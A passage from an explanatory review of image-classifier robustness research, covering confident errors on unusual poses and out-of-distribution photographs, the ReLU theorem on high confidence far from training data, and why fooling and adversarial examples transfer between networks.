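Wrong answers with 99% confidence are not typical on ImageNet-A, though the published examples include some. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, measured the confidence of ResNets of four sizes, groups of up to 30 ResNet-50s, and ResNets with a small added network for estimating uncertainty. The models' average confidence on ImageNet-A ranged from 34% to 42%, and each model gave a wrong answer with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the photographs.

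The plain ResNets and the groups were on average *more* confident on ImageNet-O than on normal photographs. The version with the added network did slightly better but still barely distinguished ImageNet-O images from normal photographs.

The selection rules explain part of this contrast. To enter ImageNet-A, a photograph had to get a low probability for the right class, but the remaining probability could be spread over many wrong classes. To enter ImageNet-O, it had to get a high probability for one wrong class. Lu and colleagues also suggest an untested reason. An ImageNet-A photograph shows a known object, so some of its features may support the right class and lower the network's confidence in a wrong one. A photograph of something unknown has no right class to compete with the one its features suggest.

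ImageNet-A is therefore good evidence that networks share mistakes, but poor evidence that they share *confident* mistakes. ImageNet-O is better evidence of shared confident mistakes, subject to the caveat about its base rate. The scores on both sets come from networks released in 2022 or earlier, so they do not show how current models would do.

### Familiar objects in random poses

A photograph can be difficult for many reasons, such as clutter, lighting or an unusual background. To isolate the effect of viewpoint, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used computer models of objects rendered in controlled positions. The team bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic, of which 20 were vehicles and most of the rest were street objects such as a traffic light and a park bench. Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of the objects when the team kept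 them upright and rotated them through a full circle at ordinary distances. This is slightly above its 77.45% on ImageNet photographs, so the rendering itself did not make the objects harder to recognise.

A pose consists of six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. The team drew each one at random:

- The three rotation angles could each take any value in a full circle, so a bus could be upside down or nose-first towards the camera.
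- The depth could take any value in a range of 28 units, which made the object anything from very large to very small.
- The horizontal and vertical positions could take any value that kept the object's centre in the frame.

The team rendered one million poses of each of the 30 objects in each of three lighting conditions, all against a plain grey background. Inception-v3's median accuracy over the objects was 3.09%. It recognised the jeep in 0.29% of poses, the school bus in 3.48% and the umbrella in 49.88%.

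A test with footballs suggests that orientation causes most of the failures. The team ran the same random procedure on three footballs, which look much the same from every side, and Inception-v3 got only 4% or 5% of those images wrong. Some of the other objects may still have been too small to recognise, since correct answers clustered at the near end of the depth range, and a football's distinctive pattern may make it easier to recognise at a distance.

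To test whether the errors transferred to other networks, Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 random poses of each object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. They tested these poses on AlexNet and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on YOLOv3, which finds objects in a scene and labels them. YOLOv3 was trained on a different dataset, MS COCO, which has only 80 classes, so its test covered the 13 objects that both datasets include.

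| Target model | Misclassified, selected poses | Misclassified, random poses | Same wrong class as Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9% | 99.67% | 10.1% of its errors |
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | not reported | 27.7% of its errors |
| YOLOv3 | 75.5% | not reported | could not be compared |

### What the base rate does to the 99.9%

The paper's abstract gives the first column as evidence that adversarial poses transfer across models. The second column comes from a later experiment in the same paper and shows AlexNet's error rate before it was retrained on odd poses. Alcorn and colleagues do not compare the two columns, but the comparison weakens that evidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of unselected poses, so selecting poses that fooled Inception-v3 raised AlexNet's error rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

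The two figures are closely comparable. According to the supplement, the team drew the unselected poses with the same random procedure, one million for each of the same 30 objects, and both figures are medians over the objects. The lighting may have differed slightly, since the selected poses came from the experiment with three lighting conditions and the later experiments used only the medium one. That difference alone could explain a gap this small.

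The test could not have shown much in any case, because the base error rate was so high. Inception-v3 was wrong on about 97% of random poses and AlexNet on 99.67%. If their errors were unrelated, both would still be wrong on about 96.6% of the poses. If ResNet-50's base rate was close to that of Inception-v3, selecting the poses raised its error rate by two or three percentage points.

Every network fails on almost all possible poses, which is a serious weakness. But a pose chosen to fool Inception-v3 is hardly more likely than any other pose to fool AlexNet, whereas photographs from ImageNet-A fool DenseNet-121 far more often than normal photographs do.

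The wrong labels are more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong class as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its own, compared with 0.1% for random picks among 1,000 classes. AlexNet's figure is roughly half its agreement with GoogLeNet on fooling images. Unlike in that test, some of the agreement could arise because the networks use certain labels often. Inception-v3 gave a typical object about 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence, but it may have used a few default labels for odd shapes on grey much more often than the rest. The paper doesn't report how often the networks agree on unselected poses, which would settle this, or how confident AlexNet and ResNet-50 were in their wrong answers.

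### An object detector trained on different photographs

YOLOv3 often failed on poses that fooled Inception-v3. YOLOv3's accuracy was 93.8% on upright views and 81.03% on random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with at least 90% confidence, but 24.5% on poses that Inception-v3 got confidently wrong.

The same poses therefore tend to be easy or hard for both models, despite their different training sets. But neither group of poses is a random sample, so the drop from 81.03% to 24.5% does not give a base rate either. Results also varied widely by object, with YOLOv3 recognising the school bus in 0.3% of the selected poses and the jeans in 69.85%. A failure could mean a wrong label, a missed object or several detections instead of one, so the 75.5% failure rate is a generous measure of shared mistakes.

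### How the choice of poses sets the base rate

AlexNet failed almost completely partly because Alcorn and colleagues varied the poses so widely. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, turned 17 objects around one axis at a time, against a mixture of matching and plain backgrounds. Across 38 more recent networks, accuracy fell by 14.5% to 45.5% compared with upright views. When they combined rotation around all three axes with changes of size, the drop grew to between 24.5% and 78.2%. But on frames from videos people filmed while walking around real everyday objects, the networks did on average only 5.2% worse than on a set of mostly ordinary views, perhaps because people rarely film objects from underneath.

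All the networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers, were least accurate when the object was turned by 90 degrees out of the plane of the image. That view often hides an object's most recognisable side.

Because the newer networks get many odd poses right, it is possible to ask whether they fail on the *same* ones.

### Poses that one network got right and wrong

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, designed a test that comes close to answering this question. They rendered 51 objects in 180 random rotations each and showed the images to a version of EfficientNet, the most robust network in the earlier comparison. For each object, they chose an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and, if there was one, a rotated view that it got wrong. This gave them 147 images.

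Five other networks then chose between two labels for each image, so guessing would score 50%. One label was correct. The other was EfficientNet's wrong answer for the poses it had got wrong, and usually its second choice for the poses it had got right.

The five networks scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right, but only 54.2%, little better than chance, on poses of the same objects that it got wrong. In the other 45.8% of those cases, they chose EfficientNet's wrong label over the right one. This is not quite label transfer, because a network free to choose any class might have picked a third one.

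Ollikka and colleagues gave the same test to 24 people, which let them check whether the poses that fooled EfficientNet were harder for people too. With unlimited time, people got 98.9% of all the rotated images right. When each image appeared for only 40 milliseconds, they scored 69.8%, close to the networks' average of 67.1%. Even then, they did not do significantly worse on the poses that had fooled EfficientNet. The networks' errors also matched one another's more closely than they matched those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds, as measured by error consistency, which corrects for overall accuracy.

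In one example, the networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", probably because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people recognised the stretcher even from a brief flash. The group that fooled EfficientNet has only 45 poses, but these results are stronger evidence for shared mistakes on odd poses than the 99.9% from Alcorn and colleagues, because they include a comparison group of rotated images and people's results make it unlikely that the difficult group was just harder in general.

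### Vision-language models on the same poses

Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models. These are not trained on ImageNet's list of classes the way the five networks were, so a weakness shared with EfficientNet is more surprising. The right-hand column below shows how much accuracy fell from the poses EfficientNet got right to those it got wrong.

| Model or group | Accuracy on all rotated images | Drop on poses that fooled EfficientNet |
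|---|---|---|
| Five image networks, average | 67.1% | 26 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% | 2.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 32 points |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 79.7% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 18 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% | 4.7 points |
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% | not significant |

Poses that fooled EfficientNet were clearly harder for both GPT-4 models and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two Gemini models made almost no errors, so they could share few with EfficientNet. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy dropped only slightly because it was already low, below 50% overall. It could score below chance because answers outside the two options counted as wrong.

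All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent tests measure related skills rather than the naming of rotated objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well image models could mark out an object from viewpoints they had not been shown. CLIP and the DINO family held up best at extreme angles, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models judged how far a task had progressed by comparing an image with a demonstration. Most did much worse when the two came from different viewpoints, but GPT-5's error score rose relatively little, from 14.6 to 20.5. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) reports that both open and proprietary models still struggle to match objects across several views of one scene. Changes in viewpoint still cause difficulty for many current models, some much more than others,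 but these results do not establish whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Searching for the worst viewpoint

Random poses show how often networks fail, but an attacker would look for viewpoints that fail reliably. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, did this with neural radiance fields. A neural radiance field is a small network that learns an object's appearance from many photographs and can then draw it from any other angle. ViewFool searches for a whole range of bad viewpoints at once, because nobody can place a real camera at one exact angle. It looks for the range that maximises

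average classification loss + λ × spread of the viewpoints

The first term is large when the classifier does badly on views from the range. The second rewards variety, and λ sets how much variety counts. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights, and it stays within limits meant to keep the object recognisable to people.

On 100 objects, 53.98% of random viewpoints within those limits fooled ResNet-50, as did 88.79% of viewpoints from ViewFool's range. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the figures were 47.52% and 82.14%. The base rates for random viewpoints are low enough that a search could fool the networks much more often, unlike in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment.

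Dong and colleagues report that these viewpoints transfer well from one model to another. Any such transfer rate should be compared with the roughly 50% that random viewpoints achieve. They also used ViewFool to build a test set, ImageNet-V, on which 40 classifiers of varied designs lost significant accuracy. A follow-up, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), found that classifiers tend to fail on different objects of the same class from similar viewpoints. For example, the angles from which ResNet-50 failed to recognize one sofa largely worked on other sofas too. An attacker might therefore find a bad angle using one sofa and reuse it on another.

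CLIP-type models are also vulnerable to unusual views. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on ImageNet-V+, a later set of images from difficult viewpoints. Without extra training on varied viewpoints, the models recognised between 37% and 53% of these images, compared with roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

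## Why are networks confident about inputs far from their training data?

Training checks a network's answers only on the training examples. Away from those examples, the class scores depend on how the network is built, and in many networks they keep rising or falling in a straight line. The gaps between the scores grow, and softmax turns large gaps into near certainty. This explains confidence on extreme inputs such as strong noise well, but it is a weaker explanation for unfamiliar photographs, which often get somewhat lower confidence than familiar ones. It also does not apply directly to vision transformers.

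### One linear classifier

The simplest case is a classifier that separates two classes, A and B, with a single weighted sum. It treats an image as a list of pixel values x, multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

score = w · x + b

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score is zero on a flat boundary between the classes and grows in proportion to the distance from it in the direction of w. Suppose the score grows by 2 per unit of distance, and the training examples of class A lie about one unit from the boundary.

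| Distance from the boundary | Score | Probability of class A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a typical example) | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

The classifier assigns much higher confidence to a point ten units out, where there is no training data, than to its training examples. Moving parallel to the boundary does not change the score, so a point can be very far from the data in that direction and still get 88% confidence. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, and the differences between the scores also grow with distance from the boundaries between classes.

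### Ten thousand images of noise

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the noise test on an MNIST network, mentioned earlier, as part of a wider comparison of classifiers. They drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and again counted an error whenever any class had a probability above 0.5. They tested the MNIST classifiers on 10,000 such images and the CIFAR-10 network on 1,000.

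| Classifier | Trained on | Errors | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression is a linear classifier with no hidden layers, so the problem does not require a deep network. In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the whole network is made of linear pieces. The network in the second row has yes-or-no outputs and can output "no" for all ten digits, but it still output "yes" for at least one of them on 68% of the noise images. The lack of a "none of these" option therefore explains only part of the 98.35%. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular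 points, made no errors.

These images are more extreme than any real picture. If valid pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the MNIST data that Goodfellow and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the noise values fall outside that range. The test is good evidence that scores become extreme far from the data, but weaker evidence of how networks score inputs that a camera could record.

As noted earlier, nearly half of the MNIST network's errors were 5s, and nearly half of the CIFAR-10 network's were frogs. The CIFAR-10 network never answered "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck", but a small change to the image was often enough to produce one of these answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved each noise image one small step in the direction that raised the probability of "truck", the network answered "truck" every time. The same method worked 24.7% of the time for "airplane",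 the hardest class, and 75.3% on average over the ten classes.

### Why scaling up an input makes a ReLU network certain

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for a large family of deep networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive (the unit is on) or outputs zero otherwise (the unit is off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions with one such function in each.

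The proof takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing number α:

1. The scaled input αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the score of each class k is α × slopeₖ + constantₖ.
3. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to α.
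4. Softmax therefore gives that class a probability that approaches one.

Suppose the slopes for three classes are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the constants are all zero. The top class then has a probability of 39% at α = 1, 84% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

The theorem applies to networks that use ReLUs or a close variant called leaky ReLUs, including networks with convolutional layers, skip connections, and average or max pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Identical weights are very unlikely in a trained network unless its output is constant. "Almost any" input excludes those for which two classes tie for the steepest slope. The input must also be free to grow without limit.

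*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the result from inputs scaled as a whole to inputs in which only some values grow and the rest stay fixed. The fixed values add a constant to each sum in the first layer, so the same proof applies to the growing values.

The theorem does not determine which class a network becomes confident in. That depends on the slopes in the last region, which depend on the network's weights. Two networks could both become certain about the same scaled-up input and still give different answers, so the theorem can explain each network's confidence without explaining why they would agree.

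### Real images have a maximum brightness

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much scaling their networks needed in practice. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They then multiplied images of uniform noise by the smallest number that produced 99.9% confidence, and clipped any pixel values above the maximum to the maximum.

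| Trained on | Mean confidence on ordinary test images | Mean confidence on blurred noise | Median scaling needed for 99.9% on uniform noise | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 times | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 times | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 times | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 times | 99.8% |

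The network's confidence stayed above 95% on nearly all of the clipped images, although they were valid images again. But they were still odd. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered darker or coloured dots.

The blurred noise in the third column was within the valid range from the start. The networks were less confident about it than about ordinary test images, but much more confident than if they had spread their confidence evenly over the classes, which would give 10% for the first three networks and 1% for the last. Hein and colleagues then searched near each noise image for a version with higher confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This raised mean confidence to 100% on all four networks.

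Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. In a linear classifier, shifting each of n pixels by ε in whichever direction increases the score adds ε × m × n to it, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and shifts of 0.25, the score rises by 19.6. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula to explain adversarial examples made with small perturbations, but it also shows how a search can reach extreme scores without extreme pixel values.

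### Each class gets more room than its examples fill

Nguyen and colleagues gave a more general explanation for their fooling images that does not depend on ReLUs. A standard classifier is a discriminative model, which learns the probability of each class given an image. They point out that such a model draws boundaries that divide the whole input space among the classes, including the parts that contain no examples. In a space with many dimensions, the region assigned to "starfish" may be vastly larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A synthetic image can therefore lie inside that region but far from both its boundaries and any photograph of a starfish.

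A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. The training set contains 50,000 of them, and the classifier has to assign a class to any other image it is given.

Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, call this overgeneralisation. In their view, networks learn good borders between classes but do not confine each class to the area around its examples. A generative model also estimates how likely an image is to occur, so it could in principle give less weight to its answer for an improbable image.

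However, a classifier that refused to answer anywhere outside its training examples would be useless. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For CIFAR-10, the distance ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. Replacing the CIFAR-10 test images with the nearest points in the hull reduced a network's accuracy from over 90% to 33%. Extending each class beyond its examples therefore helps a classifier work on new photographs. The same ability can lead an object classifier to label a liver scan "truck" with 100% confidence, an example the paper mentions.

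Dividing up the space explains why every image gets a class, but it does not alone explain why the confidence is high. A network could assign a huge region to "starfish" yet give that class a probability of only 20% in most of the region. The linear account gives a reason confidence might rise away from the boundaries, so the two explanations work best together. Nguyen and colleagues offered the division of the space as a leading hypothesis, and their experiments did not test it separately from the alternatives.

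### Unfamiliar photographs often get lower confidence

Networks are usually less confident about unfamiliar photographs than familiar ones, so confidence does not always rise with distance from the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that a randomly chosen image from a familiar dataset has a 75% to 99% chance of getting a higher softmax confidence than one from an unfamiliar dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

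Part of the disagreement comes from the word "far". Hein and colleagues mean inputs with very large values, while Pearce and colleagues mean unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values. The last layer of a network receives a list of features z and computes the score of class k, leaving out a small constant, as

scoreₖ = (length of wₖ) × (length of z) × cos(angle between wₖ and z)

Scaling up an image tends to make z longer, but an unfamiliar image tends to make it shorter, because the image contains fewer of the patterns that the network's filters learned from the training classes and respond to most strongly. A shorter z shrinks all the scores together. For example, halving scores of 2, 1 and 0 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51.

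Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in eight datasets, mostly of images but including one of text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the average distribution of the training labels, which for ten equally common classes is 10% each. The input's signal weakened in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on constants the network had learned.

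Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern. When they made small-perturbation adversarial examples for an MNIST network, the internal signals grew stronger instead of weaker, and the predictions moved away from the average. They suggest that the search for such examples finds inputs that line up unusually well with the network's weights. Fooling images also come from a search for high confidence, so the same probably applies to them, though the study did not test any. In another exception, a network that estimates people's ages from photographs gave higher estimates as the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because uneven texture resembles wrinkles.

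The confident mistakes that remain on unfamiliar photographs seem to have a different cause. Pearce and colleagues found that extrapolation contributed less than overlap, in which the network's last layer represents some unfamiliar images much as it represents training images. A photograph of rocks that a network classifies as "baseball" may be far from every baseball picture in pixels but close to them in the features the network uses.

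Some of these answers are correct. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that are supposed to contain no ImageNet classes. In the ImageNet-O sample, 20.2% of the images showed an object from one of those classes. A network that confidently names such an object is right, which weakens the evidence from ImageNet-O in the previous section.

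### What normalisation layers change

Most current networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and make it easier to train. Whether the ReLU theorem still applies depends on the kind of layer.

Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, subtracts an average and divides by a measure of spread. During training, it computes both from the current batch of images. After training, it normally uses stored constants for both, so a ReLU network with these layers is still linear on each region, and the theorem still holds. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) relies on the same distinction in a different proof, which can absorb batch normalisation into constants only when its statistics are fixed.

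Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each input's signals using their own average and spread. Signals of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do signals of 100, 200 and 300. Making the input larger eventually has almost no effect, so the gaps between the scores stop growing and step 3 of the proof fails. Vision transformers also generally use smoother functions than ReLUs, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions against applying results about ReLU networks beyond their scope.

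In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. If the network has at least one layer normalisation, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a fixed limit however far the input is from the training data. Without any, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Small real networks behaved the same way. In one test, networks were trained to predict a structural property of small proteins and then tested on larger ones. Those with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for those without, although both did almost equally well on small proteins.

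The guarantee depends on how training sets the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that no such limit holds for every set of weights that fits the training data equally well.

Limiting a network's scores doesn't usefully limit its confidence. If the top score in a ten-class network leads each of the others by 10, softmax already gives it 99.96%. Layer normalisation stops a network from becoming certain just because the input gets larger, but the network can still be very confident about inputs of ordinary scale. Kang and colleagues compared networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation, and found similar internal trends in all of them as MNIST and CIFAR-10 images became less like the training data.

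Theoretical results are mixed on whether normalisation limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that each added normalisation layer greatly reduces how steeply the output can change. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs normalised networks whose sensitivity to small perturbations still grows exponentially with depth. The construction uses specially chosen weights, so it doesn't show that training usually produces such networks.

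More direct evidence comes from searching for fooling images. Gupta and colleagues found that a vision transformer was easier to fool with static or sparse dots than two convolutional networks were, and their searches used only valid pixel values. Bitterwolf and colleagues made simple synthetic images that look nothing like photographs and used them to test eleven methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on many ImageNet networks, including vision transformers. The images were supposed to be easy to detect, but a surprising number of combinations of network and method did poorly on them, and methods that did well on natural photographs were particularly likely to fail. Unlimited linear growth cannot explain such failures in a transformer with layer normalisation. The account based on dividing up the input space can still explain them, but it does not predict how confident the transformer will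 be.

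## Why do separately trained networks choose the same wrong class?

Two networks can both be confident about an input far from their training data and still choose different classes. When they choose the same one, the most likely reason is that they learned many of the same patterns from their shared data, and that a search for an input that fools one network partly exploits those patterns. The search also exploits quirks of that network, which helps explain why many inputs fail to transfer to others. Researchers disagree about what the shared patterns are, and most of their evidence concerns adversarial examples made with small perturbations.

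### Two linear classifiers with a part in common

A hypothetical pair of linear classifiers shows how a mistake can partly carry over from one model to another. Models A and B each separate frogs from trucks with one weighted sum, and a positive score means "frog". Model A has the weights s + a, and model B has the weights s + b. The vector s (a list of numbers with a length and a direction) has length 1 and represents what both models learned from the shared data. The vectors a and b, each of length r, come from accidents of training, such as the random initial weights. All three vectors are perpendicular to one another, which is a fair simplification because unrelated random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

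Suppose someone wants model A to answer "frog" as confidently as possible. Among inputs of length t, the best one points along model A's own weights:

input = t × (s + a) / √(1 + r²)

A weighted sum is zero when the input is perpendicular to the weights, so s and a both contribute to model A's score, but only s contributes to model B's:

score of model A = t × √(1 + r²)

score of model B = t / √(1 + r²)

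With r = 1 and t = 3, the scores are 4.24 and 2.12, so model A is 98.6% confident in "frog" and model B 89.3%. Model B gives the same answer even though the search never used it, but with less confidence. The gap widens as the accidents grow:

| Length of the accidents (r), with t = 3 | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 98.6% | 89.3% |
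| 3 | 99.99% | 72.1% |

If the input instead has length 3 along a alone, then with r = 1, model A is still 95.3% confident, but model B's score is zero, so it gives each class a probability of 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images behaved much like the inputs in the table. Many kept their class on another network, usually with less confidence than on the source model. The example is too simple to show why other images changed class, since model B never prefers "truck". An ImageNet network has 999 other classes, and the score for one of them can easily exceed a weakened "frog" score.

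The example also suggests why searching against several networks at once produces inputs that transfer better to new ones. Averaging the weights of n models leaves s unchanged but shrinks the accidental part to r/√n. With r = 3, a new model's confidence rises from 72.1% for an input made on one model to 81.8% for an input made on three. The 2023 search for transferable fooling images likewise worked better when it used three ImageNet networks together than when it used one.

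The angle between the two models' weights matters here. Its cosine is 1/(1 + r²), which is 0.5 when r = 1 and 0.1 when r = 3. A deep network has no single list of weights, but its gradient with respect to the pixels plays the same role near a given image. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured the angle between models' gradients for small perturbations on classifiers that separate handwritten 8s from 9s. Models whose gradients were closer in direction were fooled by more similar perturbations. The transfer rate also depends on gradient size, because a target model with larger gradients reacts more strongly to the same change.

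### The shared linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier should have roughly the same weights whichever part of the data it learns from, since otherwise it would not generalise to new examples. Networks that resemble it would then make similar mistakes. It would be hard to explain why different networks agree on the wrong class if adversarial examples came from each network's own erratic behaviour between training points.

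They tested the idea on two shallow classifiers, linear softmax regression and a nonlinear radial basis function (RBF) network, using the perturbed MNIST digits that had fooled a deep maxout network.

| Share given the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| All digits that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only digits that the shallow classifier also got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

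Dividing the upper row by the lower one shows that softmax regression, a linear classifier, got about 65% of these digits wrong and the RBF network about 29%. The lower row corrects for that difference, and there softmax regression still agreed with the deep network far more often than the RBF network did.

The RBF network's 54.3% is also well above the 11% expected from picking at random among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a strong linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, because that network also matched softmax regression 53.6% of the time. But some digits look alike, and a perturbed 4 may tend to become a 9 on almost any classifier, so networks could agree fairly often without shared weights. The gap of 30 percentage points is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the 84.6% on its own. Goodfellow and colleagues say the hypothesis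 accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes, not all of them.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubt that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. The weights of a linear classifier that separates MNIST 3s from 7s look like the average 3 minus the average 7, and fooling it takes a clearly visible smudge of that shape. GoogLeNet, by contrast, misclassifies ImageNet photographs after changes that people cannot see and that look like fine noise when magnified. A linear classifier may therefore be a better model of what MNIST networks share than of what ImageNet networks share.

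They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so its answer changes only if the right half changes colour, which also changes the correct class. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to produce mistakes, which also depend on the data.

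The difference between two classes' average images depends only on the data, so it is a natural candidate for s in simple tasks. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) links the transfer of adversarial examples between models to how well the models align with this difference, but also gives a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

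Tanay and Griffin's own explanation involves something like the accidents a and b. If the training images hardly vary in some direction, the boundary between two classes can tilt in that direction with almost no effect on accuracy. The tilt can bring the boundary so close to the images that a tiny change moves an image across it. In their experiments, the strongest adversarial examples appeared when weak regularisation (little penalty on large weights) let the classifier overfit.

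### Patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks learn the same patterns, which predict the class but which people cannot see or do not use. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the right label, and *robust* if it still correlates with that label after the worst small change an attacker could make to the image. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

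Suppose a faint texture measures about +0.1 in photographs of frogs and −0.1 in photographs of trucks, and an invisible change to the image can shift it by 0.3. The texture helps to tell frogs from trucks, but an attacker can reverse its sign. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for using the texture. Two networks trained on the same photographs may both learn to use it, and reversing it would then mislead both.

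To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the visible content of the images was useless or misleading:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and assigned it a new label, such as "frog".
2. They changed the image slightly until a trained ResNet-50 classified it as "frog", although it still looked like a dog.
3. They trained a new network only on images altered and relabelled in this way.
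4. They tested the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In one version, they drew the new labels at random. In another, they gave each class the label of the next class in the list, so all dogs became "frog" and all frogs became "horse". They repeated both versions on a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, nine classes |
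|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the stronger evidence. With random labels, the small changes might add a faint visible trace, such as a little more green for "frog", and the network could learn from that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this can happen. In the bottom row, however, every dog is labelled "frog", and a network that learns what dogs look like will call an ordinary dog "frog". The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible animals.

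Ilyas and colleagues also made the altered images with an adversarially trained network, which depends less on fragile patterns. A new network trained on those images mostly learned the shift, giving the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8% of the time. Whether the changes contained anything useful to learn therefore depended on which network was used to make them.

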